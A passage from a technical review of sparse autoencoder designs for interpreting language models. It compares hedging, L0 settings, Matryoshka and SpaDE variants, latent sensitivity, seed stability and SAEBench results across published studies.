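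On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages positive hedging. L1 may therefore have an advantage here over designs that don't penalize activation size.

In one example that fits the theory well, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

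The comparison with random directions is a weak control. New latents point in directions where the activations vary a lot, and old latents might shift along those directions during training even if they had not been hedging. The steep rise in narrow SAEs is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small amount that remains in wide ones.

### Setting L0 too low

Even a wide SAE with enough latents can have the same problem if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argues that L0 has a correct value and that it is too low in most published SAEs.

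Their first test used five artificial features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The fifth feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the first four features each included some of the fifth, even though the researchers had started this SAE at the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents included a negative amount of the fifth feature, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

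A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned them correctly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

Training favors the mixtures because they give a lower squared error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88.

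The paper gives a small example with two features of strength 1, where the SAE can use only one latent per input. The first feature is present alone on 40% of inputs, and both are present on another 40%. The correct dictionary misses the second feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Mixing some of the second feature into the first latent, in a ratio of 60 to 40, reduces the error to 0.154. The error falls to zero if the first latent stays correct and the second points halfway between the two features, which is absorption. Too low an L0 can therefore cause both mixing and absorption.

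Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for SAEs without biases, that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum if some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use. Taken literally, the proof implies that a latent will include some of any missing feature that occurs alongside its own, even if the two are uncorrelated, but the experiments show no mixing in that case. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, since it can supply the missing feature's average contribution, so mixing reduces the error only when the features are correlated.

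The BatchTopK results should also apply to TopK, but TopK may need a larger $k$ than BatchTopK because it can't give extra latents to the tokens that contain the most features.

These results weaken the common practice of comparing activation functions by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. When L0 is too low, an SAE with mixed latents would have lower error than a perfectly correct one. For example, the original BatchTopK comparison on Gemma 2 2B used at most 64 active latents, well below the value that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for the layers it tested in that model. Part of a design's advantage at these settings could come from mixing features more effectively.

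### How can we find the right L0?

We don't know a language model's true features, so we can't count them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the decoder directions are by averaging the absolute cosine similarity of every pair. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two latents at right angles have a similarity of 0, but if each also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature, the similarity rises to 0.09.

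In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The result roughly held when the researchers packed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so the features overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's 2025 recipe showed much the same pattern, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, even though it wasn't set directly. If this carried over to language models, it would be an advantage over BatchTopK, because researchers wouldn't have to know the right L0 in advance.

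In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs did best at roughly the same L0 on sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognise known properties from a few latents. Many of the public SAEs the researchers looked up had an L0 below 100.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU's decoder directions stayed less similar to one another than BatchTopK's, and JumpReLU did better at probing. This may be because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while BatchTopK latents share a cutoff. In the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, that cutoff appeared to be too low for some latents and too high for others.

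The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. The measure also assumes that the model's features are close to orthogonal. If the model represents "dog" and "wolf" with similar directions, a correct SAE should have similar directions too, and a lower average would not mean a better dictionary.

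The best L0 also depends on the SAE and the feature, so there may be no L0 that is right for every feature. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latent for each letter was most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. These values are much lower than 200, but they come from one narrow task and a single latent per letter.

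A higher L0 also makes an SAE harder to use, because a researcher has to look at more latents on each token, perhaps 200 instead of 50. This is a reason to prefer sparser SAEs even if some of their latents are less accurate.

The L0 at the start of training also matters. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 still learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong latents. This supports recipes that start with many active latents and become sparser, such as Anthropic's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but took a lot of tuning on language models.

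### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by changing the loss instead of the activation function. Their latents come in nested groups, like Russian dolls. The first group might contain 128 latents, the second those 128 and 384 more, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the input by itself, and the loss adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S_m\Big),$$

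where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. With TopK or BatchTopK, there is no penalty term.

Suppose the first group contains only the animal latent and the second contains both latents. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses on a dog token are:

| | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.20 | 0.14 |
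| Matryoshka, first group | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Matryoshka, second group | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Matryoshka, total | 1.30 | 2.14 |

If the animal latent switches off on dogs, the first group can't reconstruct anything on a dog token. That error raises the loss far more than absorption lowers it, so the correct dictionary now has the lower loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial features with this kind of hierarchy. An ordinary SAE absorbed the general feature, while a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents did not.

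Preventing absorption can worsen reconstruction at a given L0, because some tokens then need more active latents. Suppose a dog token also contains an unrelated feature of strength 0.5, and the SAE can use two latents per token. The absorbing dictionary reconstructs the token exactly, because one latent covers both "animal" and "dog" and the other covers the unrelated feature. The correct dictionary needs both latents for "animal" and "dog", so it misses the unrelated feature and leaves a squared error of 0.25.

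This drawback seems modest in practice. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that the reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B is competitive with that of other designs in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, and that Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduce absorption. Training also takes more computation because the SAE reconstructs each input several times.

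A more basic problem is that the small inner groups are themselves narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the example, tilting the animal latent towards "dog" can lower the first group's error, as it did for the single-latent SAE. Chanin and colleagues, in *Feature Hedging*, therefore say that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Absorption and hedging push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption subtracts some of "dog" from the animal latent's encoder direction, and hedging adds some. Their remedy is to try to make these effects cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a test with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents.

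In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five groups and gave each a fixed fraction of the next larger group's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group about a third of the full dictionary's weight, did better on several benchmark measures than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. But larger weights did better on a measure of how well a misleading association can be removed from a classifier, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature at once.

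### Activation functions as assumptions about geometry

The failures described so far can occur even if every feature is a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing an activation function also means assuming that concepts are arranged in a certain way in the model's activations, and that the sparse autoencoder will miss concepts arranged differently.

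An activation function can be described as a projection, which returns the vector closest to the pre-activations from a set of allowed vectors. For ReLU, the allowed vectors are those with no negative entries. For TopK, they must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. If the pre-activations are 2.0, 0.6 and −0.3, ReLU returns (2.0, 0.6, 0), and TopK with $k = 1$ returns (2.0, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, where the ones mark the latents above their thresholds.

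For interpretation, the important property of a latent is the region of activation space where it is active. A ReLU latent is active when $w\cdot x + b > 0$, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent has the same kind of region, because its threshold only moves the boundary. A single latent of either kind can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

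This fails if concepts differ in magnitude but not in direction. Suppose one group of activations lies at distance 1 from the origin and another at distance 3 in the same direction. A boundary at 2 can separate the two groups, but a latent active on the near side will also be active at the origin and on the opposite side of it. If other concepts lie there, the latent will activate on them too.

With TopK, the region where a latent is active depends on the other latents, so its shape is more flexible. If the biases are zero, doubling an input doubles all its pre-activations and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK separates concepts by angle and can't distinguish groups that differ only in magnitude. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which works best if all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions.

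By the same reasoning, BatchTopK should share the limits of JumpReLU, since it takes the same form after training. But varying dimensions should be less of a problem for it than for TopK. Hindupur and colleagues did not include BatchTopK in their main tests.

### Testing the geometric account

To test separability, Hindupur and colleagues created clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. Straight lines could isolate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. The researchers found the latents that best detected each cluster.

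The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, although its best latent captured the far one quite well.

A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but with similar total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. A $k$ that suited the 6-dimensional cluster was therefore far too low for the 126-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and mostly avoided this problem.

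Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point $w_i$ in activation space, and its score depends on how close the input is to that point:

$$f(x) = \text{sparsemax}(-\kappa\,\|x-w_i\|_2^2).$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Sparsemax, described earlier, sets low scores to zero and makes the remaining activations add up to 1.

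If SpaDE has prototypes at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line and $\kappa = 1$, an input at 1.1 has scores of −1.21, −0.01 and −3.61, and only the second latent is active. An input at 3.2 activates only the third. SpaDE can therefore separate the near and far groups. It can also use more latents when an input is close to several prototypes.

It had perfect F1 scores in the two-dimensional test and adjusted its number of active latents to the size of each cluster. It also did best in two more realistic tests. One used a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The other applied SAEs with only 200 latents to DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes.

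These tests show that the assumptions matter, but they probably suit SpaDE better than ordinary language would. Hindupur and colleagues focus on concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb. In the animal and dog example, both features are present at once, and the SAE has to add them. SpaDE's activations always sum to 1, so apart from a constant vector, its reconstruction is a weighted average of dictionary entries. If a feature can be weak or strong, SpaDE has to represent the difference by mixing several latents, and no single activation shows the feature's strength.

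SpaDE can also divide a concept too finely. In the two-dimensional test, it split one cluster into two groups. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best SAE for every purpose, and they expect other properties of the data to matter too.

How much this affects language models depends on how many of their features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues give the example of days of the week, which language models can represent as points around a circle. If nothing else interferes, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate one day with a flat boundary. But the SAE then splits the circle across several latents, and a person looking at any one of them wouldn't see that the days form a cycle.

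## How consistent are the features and their activations?

Consistency can mean that a latent fires every time its feature occurs, that it responds in the same way whatever other features are present, or that a second training run would learn the same latent. An SAE can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Does a latent fire whenever its feature is present?

Looking at text that activates a latent can't show us where the latent fails to fire, as with the animal latent that stays off for dogs. A latent's recall, or sensitivity, is the share of its feature's occurrences on which it fires. If 1,000 tokens mention dogs and the dog latent fires on 600 of them, its sensitivity is 60%.

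To measure recall directly, we need to know everywhere the feature occurs. That is possible for first letters or chess pieces, but not for most features. We could write an explanation of the latent and look for text that fits it, but a low score might only mean that the explanation is too broad.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a latent's sensitivity without using explanations. They collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including its ten strongest examples, and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which the latent fires.

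A latent might fail to activate on a new passage because the passage is a poor imitation of the latent's real examples. To check this, people rated 62 passages that had failed to activate an apparently interpretable latent, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from real examples. Real examples got the same rating 83% of the time, so poor imitation can explain only a few of the failures.

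In a JumpReLU SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored well on sensitivity, measured as the fraction of ten new passages on which a latent fired. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on five or fewer passages, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. Ten passages give only a rough score for each latent, but chance can't explain the 82 low scores. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9, we would expect only about two to score 0.5 or lower.

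Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. At a given width, it was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. We would expect both trends from absorption, which is more common in wide and sparse SAEs, though Tian and colleagues didn't test the cause.

They also tested seven types of smaller SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity fell with width in all seven, including Matryoshka SAEs. The results were too noisy to rank most of the types, but ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma and were among the worst on Pythia, possibly because ReLU latents have more spurious weak activations. If some of the 15 passages activated the latent by accident, new passages like them would usually not activate it.

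These averages are probably too high. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the text around an example was cut to ten tokens on each side. This removed about half of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the averages cover the more common and simpler latents.

### Does the response depend on what else is present?

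A trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE always gives the same code for the same activation vector. But a feature can be present at the same strength in many different vectors, and its latent may activate on some and not on others.

With TopK, one reason is that the competition between latents described earlier suppresses many of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* compares TopK SAEs with its own training method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the same number of active latents, the two methods have similar reconstruction error when only the latents that survive the ranking count as active, but TopK does significantly worse when every latent with a positive pre-activation counts. Someone studying a TopK latent's pre-activations without the ranking would therefore see it respond to much more text than it does in the SAE's output.

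During BatchTopK training, a token's active latents also depend on the other tokens in the batch, but probably not much if the batch is large. With 8,192 tokens and an average of 64 active latents per token, the cutoff is the 524,288th largest activation in the batch, which should vary little from one batch to the next.

Other features can still affect whether a latent with a fixed threshold fires, because they can change its pre-activation. In the earlier example with three directions spaced evenly around a circle, the first latent's pre-activation falls from 1 to 0.5 when the second feature is also present. With a threshold of 0.6, the latent would fire when the first feature is present alone but not when both are present.

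### What can't a one-step encoder do?

A better algorithm could have returned the right strengths in both cases. Iterative sparse coding starts with a guess, computes what the guess fails to reconstruct, and uses that remainder to correct the guess. In the example with two features, the encoder's first guess is 0.5 for each. Subtracting the reconstruction this produces from the input leaves half of the input. Running the encoder on that remainder adds 0.25 to each activation, giving 0.75. The next step gives 0.875, and the activations approach the correct value of 1. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.06 to 0.016.

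An SAE stops after the first step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading precision for speed, since sparse coding has to solve a new optimisation problem for every input. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same dictionary. In the example, the best code reconstructs the input exactly with the same two latents, so the gap is the SAE's full squared error of 0.25.

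According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector. More training can't achieve this in the circle example, because each latent has only one encoder direction. The first latent needs the direction (1, 0.58) to measure the first feature's strength correctly when the second feature may also be present, but (1, −0.58) when the third may be present instead. Its activation is therefore wrong for some of these inputs.

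The refinement tests described earlier measured part of this gap, because they corrected the activations but kept the encoder's choice of latents.

### Do two training runs learn the same latents?

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If the SAE finds the language model's own features, the seed should make little difference.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 2,040 in another. Researchers match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their total similarity.

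Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

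"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" found that two SAEs differing only in their random seed shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. The proportion of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

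The number of shared latents also depended on the activation function. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, and Paulo and Belrose report that ReLU's advantage remained when they controlled for sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They match only the decoder directions and average the similarity over all pairs:

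$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{m(i)})\big|,$$

where $d'_{m(i)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$'s partner in the other SAE. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest scores of the seven designs tested, ahead of ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat this kind of agreement as a standard test of an SAE.

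### Why do the two studies differ?

The 42% and the 0.80 measure different things, and the experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of latents that pass the matching test | Average similarity of matched pairs |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Part of Pythia-160M | MLP output, sixth layer | Residual stream, layer 8 |
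| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| TopK result | 42% | 0.80 |

The average similarity between paired latents doesn't determine what share of them pass a cutoff. An average of 0.80 can occur when every pair has a similarity of 0.80, so all the latents pass a cutoff of 0.7, or when 70% of pairs have a similarity of 0.97 and the rest have 0.40, so only 70% pass. Chance alone also puts the average above zero, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

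Song and colleagues report that in one comparison about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so no more than that share could have passed a cutoff of 0.7. Their SAEs therefore also had a substantial minority of latents without a close match.

The measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others had 0.33. The overall average must therefore be below 0.72. (This may be partly because it includes encoder directions.)

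Width is a likely cause of the lower agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, since they found that wider SAEs shared fewer latents. Song and colleagues also tried various settings for each type of SAE and kept those with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve, not a typical result. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increased the overlap.

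A third study supports the idea that width and the stricter matching test matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they found the most similar decoder direction in each of the other SAEs and counted a match if the similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. Because the language model is different, this study can't isolate the effect of either width or the matching test.

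### Is ReLU or TopK more stable?

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They compared several types of SAE at the same width:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
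| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At similar sparsity, ReLU was much more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents was also more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, which explained about as much variance, so poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for the extra stability. JumpReLU was a good compromise. It matched the best TopK reconstruction with slightly more active latents and had about a third as many unstable latents.

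TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable, so it seems not to matter whether the limit on active features applies to a single token or a batch. Longer training made TopK more stable, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose but conflicts with Song and colleagues, who rank TopK above ReLU. The conflict may come from latents that hardly ever fire, which were much more common in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE and pulled down its average. Such latents get little training, so they may stay close to their random starting directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on twice as many tokens and used an auxiliary loss to train dead latents, so their ReLU SAEs may have had fewer latents that rarely fired. If so, Song and colleagues' ranking partly reflects how well each training recipe keeps latents firing.

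The L1 penalty itself could also make latents more stable, as it did when added to TopK training on GPT-2 in the experiment described earlier.

### Why would training runs disagree?

Song and colleagues give conditions under which two runs should agree. The main one, the spark condition, requires that no two codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same vector. They adapt a theorem implying that if two dictionaries meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a rich enough set of vectors, they are the same except for the order and scale of their entries.

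The theorem's set contains $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ vectors, or about $10^{200}$ for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with $k = 32$. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle, but not whether two real TopK SAEs will agree.

Their experiments with artificial data are more informative. With 16 features in eight dimensions and as many latents as features, the TopK dictionary had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. When they gave a TopK SAE 160 latents for 80 features, the latents still matched the true features well (0.95), but separate runs agreed less (0.77). Several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs kept different ones. This may partly explain why wider SAEs share fewer latents. Having too few latents also reduced agreement, to 0.60 with 80 latents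 for 800 features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that runs also differ because some features lie in a shared subspace that an SAE can divide up in many ways. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs learned the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar subspaces.

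The unstable latents on GPT-2 fit this pattern. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and their subspace in one run closely approximated their subspace in another. The high-frequency latents described earlier behave the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

### Group Bias Adaptation

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proposes a training method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), that directly controls how often each latent fires. It divides the latents into groups, each with its own target frequency. The default is ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, though some tests used targets as low as 0.01%.

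Gradient descent trains the weights on reconstruction error alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases:

- If a latent has fired more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a small fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
- If a latent has fired on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias by a small fraction of the average of these largest pre-activations across its group.
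- Otherwise the bias stays the same.

Suppose a latent has a target of 1% but fires on 3% of inputs, and its largest recent pre-activation is 0.5. With a fraction of 0.01, the rule lowers its bias by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the latent will fire slightly less often. The target is therefore an upper limit that the rule enforces gradually. Biases must stay between −1 and 0, so a latent for a very common feature can exceed its target.

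The paper proves that a simplified version of this method learns every feature. In that version, there is one group, the bias is fixed, and the SAE's output is so small that the latents train independently of one another. The proof also makes assumptions about the data:

- Each activation vector is a sum of a few features with positive strengths, and the feature directions are random.
- All features are about equally common, and each is sometimes strong enough to stand out.
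- Any two features rarely occur together. With $n$ features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain another must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

There must also be enough latents, and they must fire at a frequency within a suitable range. Under these conditions, with high probability, every feature has at least one latent that points almost exactly in its direction.

The theorem's limit on features occurring together is hard to meet, since it is far below 1% with 10,000 features. The theorem also doesn't cover the hierarchies that lead to absorption, because a feature like "dog" always occurs with "animal". The limit seems to matter in practice too. In tests with 256 artificial features, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

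The number of latents the theorem requires is less of a concern. If three equally strong features are present at a time and each latent fires on 1% of inputs, the theorem requires roughly a million latents per feature, but three or fewer per feature were enough in the paper's simulations. The proof treats latents as independent, but in practice, once one latent has learned a feature, training puts less pressure on the others to learn it too.

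To test seed stability, the researchers trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B activations from GitHub text, using three random seeds. GBA latents were more likely than TopK latents to reappear in all three runs, and reconstruction was about equally good. L1 was more stable than GBA in three of the four comparisons, though its reconstructions were much worse. The results therefore support the paper's claim that GBA learns more consistent features when it is compared with TopK, but not when it is compared with L1.

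The comparison also covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents in each dictionary (about 200 or 33 out of 66,000), ranked by their largest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the latent's usual level. We don't know how stable the rest were.

### Are stable latents more interpretable?

Latents that recur across SAEs are, on average, easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more SAEs had better automated explanations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, stable latents got perfect scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Unstable latents tend to respond to word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

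Unstable latents also contribute less to the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions.

A latent that appears in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but the latent's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would have found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition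 among several.

Seed stability can also reveal problems that automated explanations miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, latents could still get high interpretability scores, but very few were stable. Retraining with another seed could therefore help identify SAEs that look interpretable without reflecting anything the language model has learned.

However, stability doesn't show that a latent is correct. If absorption lowers the loss, runs with different random seeds may all learn the same animal latent that doesn't activate on dogs. ReLU SAEs may illustrate this, since they were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison but among the least sensitive in Tian and colleagues' tests.

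Combining several runs can produce more stable latents without giving up TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the directions that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. The method requires training several SAEs to get one, and the further training made some of the latents less stable.

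## Does the choice matter when the features are put to use?

People use SAEs to detect or remove a concept in a model's activations, or to steer what the model writes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a set of tests based on such uses, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. The SAEs were of seven types: ReLU with L1, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and a Matryoshka SAE that uses BatchTopK. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. Each was trained on half a billion tokens, using the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) or Pythia-160M (layer 8).

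### What SAEBench measures

Three of the eight measures have already come up: loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption. The absorption measure here also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

Sparse probing tests whether one latent is enough to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a classifier on that latent alone.

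RAVEL tests whether related facts can be changed separately. The researchers copy some latents' values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score is the average of the two success rates, so if the country changes in 80% of cases and the language stays the same in 70%, the score is 0.75.

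For unlearning, researchers find latents that fire on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then do worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on other subjects.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier. For example, a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses partly learns to detect gender if all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero, usually 20 of them. If those latents hold everything about gender and nothing else, the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes. Zeroing the latents for one class should make the classifier for that class less accurate without affecting the others.

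These last two are stricter than steering tests in one respect. Steering with a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many more, but zeroing removes a concept only if we have found all of its latents.

### Which type did best?

The results below are for the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK best at an L0 below 100, ReLU worst |
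| Automated interpretability | Often better at low L0 |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka best at an L0 of 40 to 200, but ReLU best overall, at an L0 above 200 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Unlearning | ReLU comparable to the others |

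Matryoshka's lead was largest on absorption and spurious correlation removal, where Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40%. This lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200. All the SAE types scored nearly the same on sparse probing, although every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 that a classifier scores when it uses the same number of raw entries from the activation vector instead of SAE features.

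The biggest improvement in the comparison was that of Matryoshka SAEs over plain BatchTopK SAEs. Both use BatchTopK, so the improvement must come from the nested loss, not the activation function.

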